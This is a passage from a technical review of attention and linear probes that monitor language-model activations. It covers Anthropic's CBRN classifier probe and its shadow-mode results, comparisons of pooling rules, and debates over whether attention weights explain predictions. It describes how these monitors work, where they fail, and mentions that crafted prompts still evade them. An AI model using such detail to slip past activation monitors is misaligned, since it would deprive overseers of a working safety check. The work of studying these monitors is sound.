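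This design still learns importance separately from evidence, since W₂ sets the gates and W₁ the features. Unlike softmax weights, the gates do not have to add up to 1, so a longer text does not shrink them. The design also keeps the lowest values, so it can use strong evidence against an attack, which MultiMax discards. Each value comes from one token, so the output can still be traced to particular tokens. Kramár and colleagues did not test the gates and the lowest values separately, and the program also has extra penalties in its training loss, so it is unclear which change helped.

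The program closed about half the gap between the attention probe and a perfect one on the search's own measure. The error fell less on the main tests, from 3.53% to 2.53%, and Kramár and colleagues suspect that the search partly exploited noise in its measure. The search also had an advantage over the hand-made designs because its scoring used some long prompts. They argue that this did not contaminate the results much, since the program also does well with another model and other data. But those data contain no change in length, so this doesn't test how the program would handle long prompts that weren't used to select it.

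### The same designs without a change in length

For that check, they trained the probes on activations from Gemma-2 9B, using public datasets on topics such as ethics, truthfulness and news, with training and test texts from the same source. The plain attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983 across the nine datasets in their table. The design found by automated search scored the same, MultiMax and rolling-window attention both scored 0.979, and a logistic regression from earlier work scored 0.951. The paper's text gives somewhat lower medians, such as 0.975 for attention, but nearly the same ranking. Plain softmax weights therefore do at least as well as the alternatives when length does not change, and they fail on long prompts because they do not generalise to the greater length.

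The lead over logistic regression is weaker evidence for learned weights because the attention probe also has an MLP and ten heads. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the MLP explains why this probe scored 0.94 on a dataset about everyday morality, where an earlier attention probe scored 0.86. Their linear mean probe reached only 0.815, far below the logistic regression, which they attribute to training settings tuned for much larger probes. If the same settings held back the linear mean probe in the Gemini tests, comparing attention with that probe's 6.18% error overstates the benefit of attention there.

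### Probes at Anthropic

Anthropic runs a linear probe that has no query vector. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the probe, which monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reads the activations of all layers and gives a score at each token as the model writes.

Cunningham and colleagues use the softmax only in training. They average the scores over each run of 16 tokens, compute a loss for every run, and weight the losses by a softmax over the averages, so the runs that look most harmful dominate the total loss. This helps because each conversation has only one label, and two conversations may share a harmless opening before one turns harmful. An unweighted loss would push the probe towards 50% throughout that opening, but the softmax gives the opening little weight as long as its scores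 are low. In use, the probe keeps only a running average in which older scores fade, and it has no token weights to display.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned language model examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first stage can produce more false alarms because it passes a conversation on instead of refusing it. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on production traffic in shadow mode, recording its decisions without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. A production monitor can evidently work without separate token weights, although these figures do not show whether an attention probe would have done better. Deliberately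 crafted prompts can still get past both companies' systems.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026) do compare the pooling rules in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, a follow-up with Anthropic co-authors. They argue that rules favouring a few high-scoring tokens cause false alarms when harmless conversations contain technical terms. Their own rule averages the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and, during training, penalises uneven scores in harmless texts. They intend this to require evidence from several places, but neighbouring windows overlap, so the eight may cover as few as 23 tokens.

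The table averages their results for two small models. Scores are AUROC percentages, computed only over false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. The chemistry tests compare requests about chemical weapons with seven kinds of harmless text, including ordinary chat. The high-stakes tests are the six from McKenzie and colleagues.

| Test and model | Mean | Softmax | Attention | Rolling-window attention | Anthropic's earlier probe | Eight windows |
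|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.7 | 67.0 | 75.1 | 70.2 | 78.9 | 81.7 |
| Chemistry, Qwen3-8B | 48.8 | 63.6 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| Ordinary chat only, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.7 | 83.8 | 57.4 | 77.0 | 83.7 | 87.6 |
| Ordinary chat only, Qwen3-8B | 55.9 | 78.0 | 57.7 | 73.1 | 80.5 | 86.8 |
| High-stakes, Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1 | 67.7 | 69.7 | 62.8 | 65.9 | 66.5 |
| High-stakes, Qwen3-8B | 68.3 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 67.2 |

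Attention beats softmax by 1 to 8 points in all four averages over several datasets, which adds to the evidence that separate weighting can improve accuracy. The gains are largest on harmless chemistry texts, such as those in the ChemPile collection, where attention scored 88.1 with the Llama model and softmax scored 61.5. One would expect this gap if tied weights pick out chemical terms regardless of context.

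On ordinary chat, attention scores 20 to 26 points below softmax and barely above the mean. This may be because the training set for these tests contained only harmful and harmless questions about chemistry, so the query vector was not trained to pick out the tokens that matter in other conversations. He and colleagues do not test this explanation. The ranking also reversed on Anthropic's internal set of biology conversations, where softmax scored 73.1 with Gemma-2 9B and attention scored 32.1. For a monitor used mostly on ordinary conversation, these losses could outweigh the gains on technical text.

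## What the learned weights look like, and how they compare with labelled evidence

An accuracy score does not show which tokens a probe relied on. The simplest way to find out is to look at the weights. A stricter way is to compare the weights with words or image regions that someone has marked as evidence.

### How spread out the weights are

EleutherAI measured how concentrated its probes' weights are by computing their entropy. For one head on one text of n tokens, this is

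H = −Σᵢ αᵢ ln αᵢ

The entropy H is 0 when one token has all the weight, and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n tokens have the same weight. Because this maximum grows with the length of the text, EleutherAI compares each entropy with the maximum for the same number of tokens. The ratio H / ln n runs from 0 to 1.

In the six-token request about a jammer, the mean probe has a ratio of 1 by definition. The attention probe has an entropy of 1.45 and a ratio of 0.81, while the softmax probe has an entropy of 0.29 and a ratio of 0.16. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, which is 4.2 for the attention probe and 1.3 for the softmax probe.

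EleutherAI averaged the entropies over heads and test texts for probes with one, two and eight heads. The weights were generally more spread out in probes with more heads, and the ratio varied a lot between datasets. EleutherAI does not explain the trend. Every head starts with uniform weights, so part of the reason may be that eight heads fit the labels before any of them has moved far from uniform. Averaging over heads can also hide a head with concentrated weights. If one head has a ratio of 0.3 and the other seven stay at 1, the average is 0.91.

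Even for a single head, very different weights can have the same ratio. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a head that puts half its weight on one token and spreads the rest evenly has a ratio of 0.60. So does a head that spreads nearly all its weight evenly over 63 tokens. A heat map of the first head would show one bright token, while a heat map of the second would show 63 moderately bright ones.

### The words with the most weight

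For each dataset, EleutherAI also published the examples that most strongly activated its single-head probe. It calls the attention patterns "sometimes illuminating" and describes one, in which the probe attends to gendered words in a dataset of biographies.

The meaning of this result depends on the probe's task. The biographies are labelled with both occupation and gender, and EleutherAI does not state which one the probe predicted. If it predicted gender, a word like "she" is the evidence. If it predicted occupation, it may have used gender as a shortcut, since some occupations in the data have far more women than others. Someone marking the evidence for a person's occupation would probably not mark "she", so the probe's weight on it would count as an error when compared with those marks. But the probe may have used the word, and the weight would then correctly reflect a real problem in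 the data.

Examples chosen for strong activation can't show how often this happens. Estimating the rate would require a random sample of texts, a rule for which words count as gendered, and a baseline. For instance, if gendered words make up 5% of the tokens, a probe with uniform weights would already give them 5% of the weight.

### Reading three maps together

A weight map also cannot show which way "she" moved the output, which requires the scores and the contributions. The table uses made-up numbers for a probe that distinguishes nurses (positive) from surgeons (negative), applied to the sentence "She joined the surgical team."

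| Token | Weight | Score | Contribution | Output if the token drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.45 | +2.0 | +0.90 | −0.40 |
| surgical | 0.05 | −3.0 | −0.15 | +0.87 |
| team | 0.10 | −1.0 | −0.10 | +0.87 |
| full stop | 0.30 | +0.1 | +0.03 | +0.93 |
| joined, the (each) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | +0.72 |
| **Output** | | | **+0.68** | |

"She" and the full stop are the brightest tokens on the weight map, but the full stop is barely visible on the contribution map. It still lowers the output because its weight leaves less for the other tokens, and dropping it would raise the output more than dropping "surgical" would.

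"Surgical" stands out only on the score map. It has the strongest evidence in the sentence, which points to a surgeon, but the probe gives it 5% of the weight. A plain average of the same scores would be −0.32, so the weighting reversed the prediction.

*Interpretable and Interactive Deep Multiple Instance Learning for Dental Caries Classification* (2021) uses a pair of maps like this for dental X-rays. One shows a prediction for each patch, and the other shows how much each patch counts toward the overall classification. These weights do not have to add up to 1. If an X-ray contains two decayed patches and one is enough for a diagnosis, removing the other should leave the output unchanged, so a patch can hold clear evidence even if removing it has no effect.

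### An exact attribution beside attention weights

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) compares a contribution map with attention weights for a related kind of probe, which predicts the relation between two entities, such as a bridge and the river it crosses. The probe reads the language model at a single position, just before the model generates the second entity, so it has no query vector or pooling weights.

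The probe's inputs come from the language model's own attention heads. Each head adds up vectors from the earlier tokens, weighted by the model's attention. Since the probe is linear, its output can be split over those tokens:

TokenScore(j) = Σₘ Δwₘ xₘⱼ

Here xₘⱼ is the part of input feature m that the model's attention brought in from token j. Δwₘ is the probe's coefficient on that feature for the predicted relation, minus a weighted average of that feature's coefficients for the other relations. A positive TokenScore means that the token supports the predicted relation. Popovič and Färber stress that the score explains the probe's decision and not the language model's internal computation.

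Popovič and Färber compared TokenScore with the model's average attention weights and with a gradient-based attribution. They report from manual inspection that TokenScore was highest on words relevant to the relation more often than the other two were, at least when the probe was right, but they did not count how often. In a sentence about a bridge, "crosses" and "bridge" both had high TokenScores. When they drew the attention weights, they left the first token out of the colour scale because its weight was consistently larger than the rest. Otherwise it would have been the most prominent token, whether or not it was relevant to the relation.

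This is only indirect evidence about attention probes, because the attention weights belong to the language model and not to the probe.

Popovič and Färber used the whole test set to measure whether their probes relied on characteristic words. They gave the probe five examples each of 16 relations and scored how typical each word was of each relation in those examples. Across four models, the rank correlation between these lexical scores and TokenScore averaged only 0.10 to 0.12. Between 5% and 8% of the probe's errors met their criterion for a lexical shortcut, which required a correlation of at least 0.30 and at least half of the positive TokenScore on typical words. They conclude that such words are not the main driver of the probe's decisions.

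The result is less clear than the low correlation suggests. On average, almost half of the positive TokenScore fell on typical words, but this is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all tokens those words make up. The analysis covers only TokenScore, so it doesn't show whether the attention weights would have matched the typical words better or worse.

### Comparisons with marked words

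If someone marks the words that make a text false or harmful, a researcher can check whether a probe highlights the same words. *Try training token-level probes*, a post about a short research sprint, did this for false statements. A language model wrote about 500 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and a second model marked the false tokens. Filtering left about 100 usable sets of marks. The probes used activations from layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model.

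Probes trained with one label per text highlighted the wrong words. The mean probe's highest-scoring token was often the same in the correct and incorrect answers, so it didn't help tell them apart. A probe trained on labels for individual tokens mostly highlighted the false word and nothing else, but it failed on examples involving Warsaw and Sofia. These observations come from five held-out pairs that the post describes as "lightly cherry picked". The token-label probe also did not immediately generalise to statements in another format.

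The mean probe's token scores still account exactly for its output. They can miss the false word because a probe can classify a whole text from scores spread over many tokens. The comparison measures how well the scores locate the false word, which matters if, as the post proposes, another model will follow up on the suspicious passage.

Labels on individual tokens also seemed to help with classifying whole statements, since the token-trained probe beat the mean probe. But the token-trained probe used a different split of the data, and the post warns that its result may have been luck. The post suggests an attention probe with a penalty that favours concentrated weights, but does not test any attention probe.

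A probe can also miss the marked word because the error only becomes detectable later in the sentence. In "The human heart has two chambers", the marked word is "two", but nothing is wrong with the statement until "chambers". A probe that puts its weight on "chambers" may have found the first position where the error can be detected, but a strict comparison with the mark would count this as a miss.

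The annotations can be too narrow. In one of Popovič and Färber's examples, the text calls a sea serpent "Jörmungandr" and gives "World Serpent" as another name. The annotation marks "World Serpent" as the subject, while TokenScore highlights "Jörmungandr". Popovič and Färber consider both readings arguably correct.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) marks text in larger units, entities such as names and dates, and labels each one as hallucinated or supported. Every token in an entity gets the entity's label, and tokens outside the marked entities count as negative. The probe gives each token a probability, and an entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. Because the labels train the token scores directly, the probe does not need separate weights to find the evidence.

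Because the evaluation takes the highest probability within each entity, a probe gets full credit for a hallucinated name whether it responds to the first token or the last. Good results would therefore show that the probe finds the right entity, but not that it finds the right token within it. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), the training loss combines token labels with a term that favours sparse outputs, so when a probe trained this way highlights only a few words, that is partly a result of the loss.

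### Attention heatmaps in pathology

The most extensive comparisons come from pathology, where researchers cut a scan of a tissue slide into thousands of patches and run each one through a frozen image encoder. A small trained model then weights the patches and classifies the slide. This design closely resembles an attention probe, with patches in place of tokens. It comes from Ilse and colleagues, who concluded that the weights "can be used to create a reliable heatmap".

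These heatmaps are easier to interpret than token weights. The encoder normally processes each patch separately, so a high weight refers to that patch alone, whereas a token's activation also holds information from the text before it.

Many papers support their heatmaps with selected slides. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) shows a lung cancer slide where the attention weights overlap with the tumour region that pathologists outlined. In *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), pathologists reviewed the heatmaps and found them consistent with tumour-relevant regions. The paper calls this qualitative evidence, not pixel-level validation. Like EleutherAI's examples, these slides show that sensible-looking weights can occur, but not how often.

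*Information-driven Fusion of Pathology Foundation Models for Enhanced Disease Characterization* (2025) uses a measure that could give a rate. It counts a patch as attended if its weight is above a given percentile, then calculates the share of tumour tissue and the share of normal tissue that are attended. Reporting both shares allows a comparison with random weights, which would cover about 10% of each kind of tissue with a threshold at the 90th percentile. Counting how many attended patches lie in the tumour would be misleading, since random weights would score 60% on a slide that is 60% tumour.

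Agreement with a pathologist's outline may also be partly a product of training. Waqas, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *The Next Layer*, report smooth attention maps that align with expert annotations. Their training loss penalises attention to the background and includes a term for the neighbours of the patches with the most weight, which encourages smooth maps. Their design also has no separate query vector. A patch's weight comes from the classifier's own scores, added up over all classes:

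αⱼ = Σₖ exp(zⱼ·wₖ + bₖ) / Σᵢ Σₖ exp(zᵢ·wₖ + bₖ)

Here zⱼ is the vector for patch j, and wₖ and bₖ are the classifier's parameters for class k. A patch gets a high weight if it scores highly for any class, much as in a softmax probe. The reported alignment is therefore not evidence about separately learned weights.

Pathologists' outlines share the limitation Jacovi and Goldberg describe for human-marked evidence. If a model has learned to recognise a hospital's staining method, which is visible all over the slide, a faithful heatmap would agree poorly with the outline. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends attention maps for quick visualisation and advises confirming them with higher-resolution methods or expert annotations. However, annotations can confirm only that a map highlights the tumour.

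*Do Foundation Models See Biology?* (2026) checks attention maps against a physical measurement instead of a human outline, so the maps are not judged by what a pathologist expects to see. It trains attention models on top of six frozen encoders to predict genetic changes in brain tumours. It then compares tissue with high and low attention using spatial transcriptomics, which measures gene activity at many points on a slide. A difference in gene activity between the two regions would not establish that the model relied on any visible signs of that difference.

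### Weights, scores and contributions against known evidence

In artificial data, researchers can decide in advance which items are evidence. Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, built collections of handwritten digits with three labelling rules:

- In "4-Bags", the class depends on whether the collection contains an 8, a 9, both or neither.
- In "Pos-Neg", the digits 4, 6 and 8 count for the positive class and 5, 7 and 9 count against it. The label is positive if more different digits count for it than against it.
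- In "Adjacent Pairs", the label is positive if the collection contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4.

They compared several ways of explaining the trained models. If the attention model's final classifier is linear, three of these methods correspond to the weight, score and contribution maps. The attention method uses the weights directly. The "single" method gives the model one item at a time, which sets that item's weight to 1, so the output is the item's score plus the constant b, converted to a probability.

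The third method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the output and divides it among the inputs, layer by layer. At the pooling step, Hense and colleagues hold the weights fixed and divide each dimension d of the pooled vector in proportion to αₖzₖd, the amount that item k added to it. With a linear classifier θ, the pooled dimension accounts for θd Σₖ αₖzₖd of the output, so item k receives

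Σd θd αₖzₖd = αₖ(θ·zₖ)

This is its weight times its score. The equivalence follows from Hense and colleagues' formulas, apart from constants and small corrections for numerical stability, although they don't describe their methods in these terms.

The table shows how well each method separated the digits that support a class from those that count against it. The score is the average of two areas under precision-recall curves, one for ranking supporting digits highest and one for ranking opposing digits lowest. The maximum is 1.

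| Task | Random values | Weights | Scores ("single") | Contributions (LRP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-Bags | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Pos-Neg | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Adjacent Pairs | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

On Pos-Neg, the weights did barely better than random values, although the model itself classified the collections with an AUROC of 0.97. This doesn't show that the weights fell on irrelevant digits, because even a weight map that highlighted every relevant digit and no others would do badly. It would give high values to the opposing digits, which are supposed to have the lowest. The result shows how much information a reader misses by relying on weights when some digits support a classification and others oppose it.

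The scores did almost as well as the contributions, which suggests that most of the information about direction is in the value vector. Both did worse on Adjacent Pairs, where a 2 is evidence only if there is also a 1 or a 3. A score computed from one digit at a time cannot take this into account.

### Weights as an account of the prediction

For real slides, nobody knows the true evidence for a prediction such as a genetic mutation, so Hense and colleagues tested faithfulness instead. They removed patches, starting with those a method ranked highest, and recorded the model's prediction for the correct class after each step. If the ranking is good, the prediction falls quickly and its average over the process is low. The table gives these averages for the attention model.

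| Task | Random order | Weights | Scores ("single") | Contributions (LRP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tumours in lymph nodes | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Distinguishing two lung cancers | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Detecting papillomavirus (HPV) in head and neck cancer | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Predicting a TP53 mutation in lung cancer | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

The weights came closest to the other methods on tumour detection, where a single malignant patch makes the whole slide positive. Ilse and colleagues made the same assumption when they proposed weights as a proxy for item scores. The weights were almost useless for HPV, where a slide can contain evidence in both directions. In one slide that a more complex model wrongly classified as HPV-negative, LRP showed evidence for the virus at the edge of the tumour and stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist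 found more immune cells at the edge, a known but not always decisive sign of HPV. The attention map did not separate the two regions.

Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, extended this test to 60 settings, combining ten datasets, two frozen encoders and three kinds of model. They removed patches in 100 steps, once from the highest-ranked down and once from the lowest-ranked up, and measured faithfulness as the area between the two prediction curves. They ranked six methods and a random baseline on every slide. The single-item method had the best average rank, 1.8 out of 7, followed by LRP at 2.1. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path to the input, averaged 2.8. Attention and two simpler gradient methods averaged between 4.4 and 5.9.

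Across the settings, attention maps were usually closer to the random baseline than to the three best methods, though they were more competitive in classification than in regression or survival prediction. Unlike an attention probe, two of the three kinds of model mix information between patches before pooling, so the overall ranking may understate how well the weights work in a probe.

One example does use the simpler design. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues trained an attention model on breast cancer slides to predict a score for defective DNA repair, and asked which tissue pushed the prediction above or below 42, the clinical cutoff. On the slide they show, the attention map highlighted much the same structures as the other maps, but it did not distinguish tissue that raised the prediction from tissue that lowered it. Across the test set, the attention maps were often no more faithful than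 random ones. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues warn that experts may interpret such maps according to their expectations, and experts have little reason to doubt a map that highlights the right structures.

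## Tests that replace the weights or remove tokens

The removal tests on pathology slides resemble earlier experiments on text. In 2019, three pairs of researchers tested whether attention weights explain a text classifier's prediction and disagreed about what the results meant.

The researchers trained each network end to end instead of training a probe on a fixed model, so the hidden states and the weights that pooled them developed together. Most of the networks used a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text forwards and backwards, so every hidden state can reflect every word. The steps after the hidden states were computed were nearly the same as in an attention probe. Conclusions about those steps carry over to probes unless they depend on the hidden states adapting to the weights, because a probe cannot change the model's activations.

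### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that faithful weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions.

To test the first property, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One ranked words by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input while the weights stay fixed. The other ranked them by leave-one-out, the change in output after deleting the word and running the classifier again. They used Kendall's τ to measure agreement, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives averages over texts. The "no context" column is for a simpler network that computes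 each hidden state from one word alone.

| Texts | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, no context | Leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Posts about baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| World news (AG News) | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Hospital summaries, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Hospital summaries, chronic anaemia | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.44 |

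Attention weights agree only weakly with the gradient and leave-one-out rankings when the encoder is an LSTM, and much more strongly when it encodes each word without context. Jain and Wallace suspect that this is because the LSTM computes its weights from hidden states that mix many words, while a heat map shows those weights over single words. They acknowledge that a text's many irrelevant words add noise to τ. But that noise should also have lowered the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out rankings, which averaged more than 0.2 higher than attention's agreement with either.

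Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, dispute most of the paper but find this part convincing. The test is still hard to apply to a probe. With the weights fixed, the gradient of a linear attention probe's output with respect to activation aᵢ is αᵢθ_v. Its length is proportional to the weight, so ranking the tokens by gradient or by weight would give the same order whatever the probe had learned. Taking the gradient back through the language model to the words avoids this problem, but low agreement could then just reflect how much the model's layers mix information from different words.

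Leave-one-out is more informative. In the six-token request about a jammer, "research" has almost three times the weight of "jammer", but dropping "research" from the sum moves the output by 0.61, while dropping "jammer" moves it by 0.75, because the score for "jammer" is much further from the output.

### Shuffled weights and the uniform baseline

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace kept each text's hidden states but shuffled its weights among the words 100 times, and recorded the median change in the predicted probability. One negative film review had a predicted probability of 0.01 of being positive, and its heat map made the word "waste" look responsible. Shuffling the weights changed the probability by a median of only 0.006. Across the datasets, many texts with one dominant weight showed similarly small changes. The main exception was hospital summaries of patients with diabetes,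 where shuffling often changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these summaries are near-certain signs of the disease.

Changes in probability can understate the effect of shuffling. If the median change took the review from 1% to 1.6%, the output before conversion to a probability rose by about 0.5. The same rise would take a text from 50% to 62%.

To test whether the classifiers needed attention weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network again with equal weights on all tokens and compared the F1 scores.

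| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On the last three datasets, classifiers did almost as well with equal weights as with learned ones. In such cases, it is unsurprising that shuffling the learned weights has little effect. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets from their later tests.

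For a linear probe, the average output over all possible shuffles of the weights equals the output with equal weights. Each token's weight averages 1/S over the shuffles in a text of S tokens, so the average output is the plain mean of the token scores. In the jammer request, the shuffled outputs average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.75, compared with the probe's actual output of −0.91. If all the tokens in a text had similar scores, no shuffle could change the output much.

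A shuffle test measures how much the weighting matters for a particular text. When it matters little, a heat map with one bright word makes that word look more influential than it is, even if the probe used exactly the weights shown.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much the weights vary by chance. They trained eight networks that differed only in their random seeds and compared the weights on each text. The weights changed little between seeds on SST, but they varied a lot on summaries of patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace constructed for those summaries less remarkable. The same check would be easy for probes, since Kramár and colleagues already trained each design with 100 seeds.

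### Why equivalent weightings always exist

Besides shuffling weights at random, Jain and Wallace searched each text for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and 0.69 for sets that put their weight on entirely different tokens.

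For many texts, the search found weights close to that maximum, though summaries of patients with diabetes were again an exception. In the film review, most of the weight moved from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the output, so presenting either heat map as the explanation is misleading.

In reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the search treated every weight as a free number, separate from the network that computes it, and started over for each text. A binary prediction depends on a single number, and an average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so many sets of weights can produce the same number. They also argue that weights can be an explanation without being the only one.

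For an attention probe with one head, we can count these alternatives. Take a text of S tokens whose scores are not all equal. Any weights that give the same output f must satisfy two equations:

α₁ + α₂ + … + α_S = 1

α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_Sv_S = f

Two independent equations in S unknowns leave a set of solutions with dimension S − 2. The weights must also be positive, but softmax weights always are, so they can change slightly in any of these S − 2 directions and stay positive. The six-token request has a four-dimensional set of equivalent weightings, and a review of 179 tokens has a 177-dimensional one.

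Some of them look nothing like the original. A weight of 0.456 on "purposes" with the rest on the fillers "a", "for" and "my" also gives −0.91. "Jammer" and "research" have no weight at all, so a reader of this heat map would have no idea that the request's most alarming word had played a part. (A softmax cannot produce a weight of exactly zero, but it can come as close as needed.)

Such alternatives exist for every probe and every text of three or more tokens with differing scores, so we learn nothing about a particular probe by finding one. Finding one also doesn't make the original weights an unfaithful account of the output, just as someone who got 4 by adding 2 and 2 still got it that way even though 3 and 1 have the same total.

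Tutek and Šnajder accept that any text has infinitely many alternative weightings, but they still count it in a classifier's favour if changing the weights easily changes its decisions, because fewer alternatives then give the same decision. In a linear probe, the set of exactly equivalent weightings has dimension S − 2 no matter how sensitive the output is to the weights. A wider spread of scores does narrow the range of weightings that give nearly the same output.

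An alternative set of weights means more if a single query vector produces the weights for every text in a dataset. Using only one text hardly restricts the weights, because if the text's activations are linearly independent, then for any set of positive weights, some query vector produces it. With N texts, keeping every output the same imposes N conditions on the query vector. If N is smaller than the number of entries in the vector, it can always take a small step in some direction that leaves all N outputs practically unchanged. McKenzie and colleagues trained on about 8,000 texts with activations of 8,192 entries, so matching the original probe's outputs on their entire training set would not be enough, and the alternative query vector would have to match them on new texts too.

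### Weights that a trained model has to produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran a test of this stricter kind on LSTM classifiers. They trained a second network to imitate the predictions of the first while using different weights. For each text, the training loss was

L = |p_a − p_b| − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

Here p_a and p_b are the probabilities from the adversary and the original network, and α_a and α_b are their attention weights. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and λ sets how strongly the training rewards that difference. For each dataset, the table shows the adversary with the highest F1 among those whose weights had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of at least 0.4 from the original network's weights.

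| Dataset | F1, original | F1, adversary | Average change in probability | Difference in weights (maximum 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

When λ was 0, the second network only had to imitate the predictions, and the weights differed by 0.04 to 0.10. The larger differences in the table therefore come from the reward for differing. How far the weights could move without a large loss of F1 depended on the dataset. At a λ of 0.001, the difference reached 0.615 on IMDB with an F1 of 0.905, but on Diabetes a difference of 0.646 reduced the F1 to 0.690.

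These results partly support both sides. Models can make the same predictions across a whole test set with very different weights, as Jain and Wallace had suspected. But Wiegreffe and Pinter show that searching for alternative weights separately for each text makes this look considerably easier than it is.

Tutek and Šnajder found it hard to draw conclusions when they repeated the experiment. An adversary that has to copy the original network's predictions also has to copy its mistakes, which may lead it to learn the same patterns in the data and similar weights. Without knowing which words would make a reasonable explanation, nobody can tell whether very different weights are misleading or just another good explanation.

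The result is also hard to use against the original weights because the adversary is a separate network whose LSTM can learn to store information at different positions. The adversary's weights may describe its own calculation as accurately as the original weights describe the first network's.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the weights help a simpler classifier. They trained an MLP that processes each word separately, and pooled its outputs using weights from outside the MLP. The table gives F1 scores.

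| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on all tokens | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the MLP | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary (λ = 0.001) | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The MLP performed better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, which is good evidence that the LSTM's weights were not arbitrary. It performed much worse with the adversary's weights, except on the Anaemia dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the ordinary weights capture something meaningful about the words that an adversary cannot easily reproduce.

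That conclusion is about how informative the words are on their own. Training rewards the adversary most for putting weight on tokens that had almost none in the original network, and these are often uninformative words. In an LSTM, the hidden states at those words can still carry information from the rest of the text, but the MLP has no access to it. Weights can therefore fail this test and still accurately describe how the adversary reached its output. An attention probe would fail for the same reason if it relied on a full stop because the activation there summarised the sentence.

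A version of this test for attention probes could be cleaner. The researcher would keep the activations and the value vector fixed, train a second query vector to give the same outputs with different weights, and compare the two probes on new texts. Neither probe could move information between positions, so if their outputs still matched while their weights differed, different sets of tokens would support the same outputs. The weights would then be poor evidence of where the information is.

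### Erasing the items with the most weight

To test the weights, Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set those of selected items to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran only the last part of the classifier. This removes an item's hidden state from the average but leaves the text and all the other hidden states unchanged. They deliberately chose an easier standard than Jain and Wallace had, requiring a weight to reflect only the importance of the hidden state it multiplied, not that of the original word.

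Serrano and Smith used one dataset of questions sorted into ten topics and three datasets of reviews sorted by rating. Some of their classifiers pooled words directly into a representation of the text. Others pooled words into sentences and then sentences into the text, and for these they tested only the final pooling step. For each dataset and pooling scheme, they compared recurrent networks, networks that took context only from nearby words, and networks that used no context.

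Erasing the item with the most weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one. When it didn't, the two items tended to have similar weights. But erasing the top-weighted item often had only a small effect. For the recurrent networks that pooled sentences, neither erasing the top-weighted sentence nor erasing a random one changed the decision in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. Most of these texts had ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences may each contain enough evidence, such as repeated mentions of sport in a question about sport.

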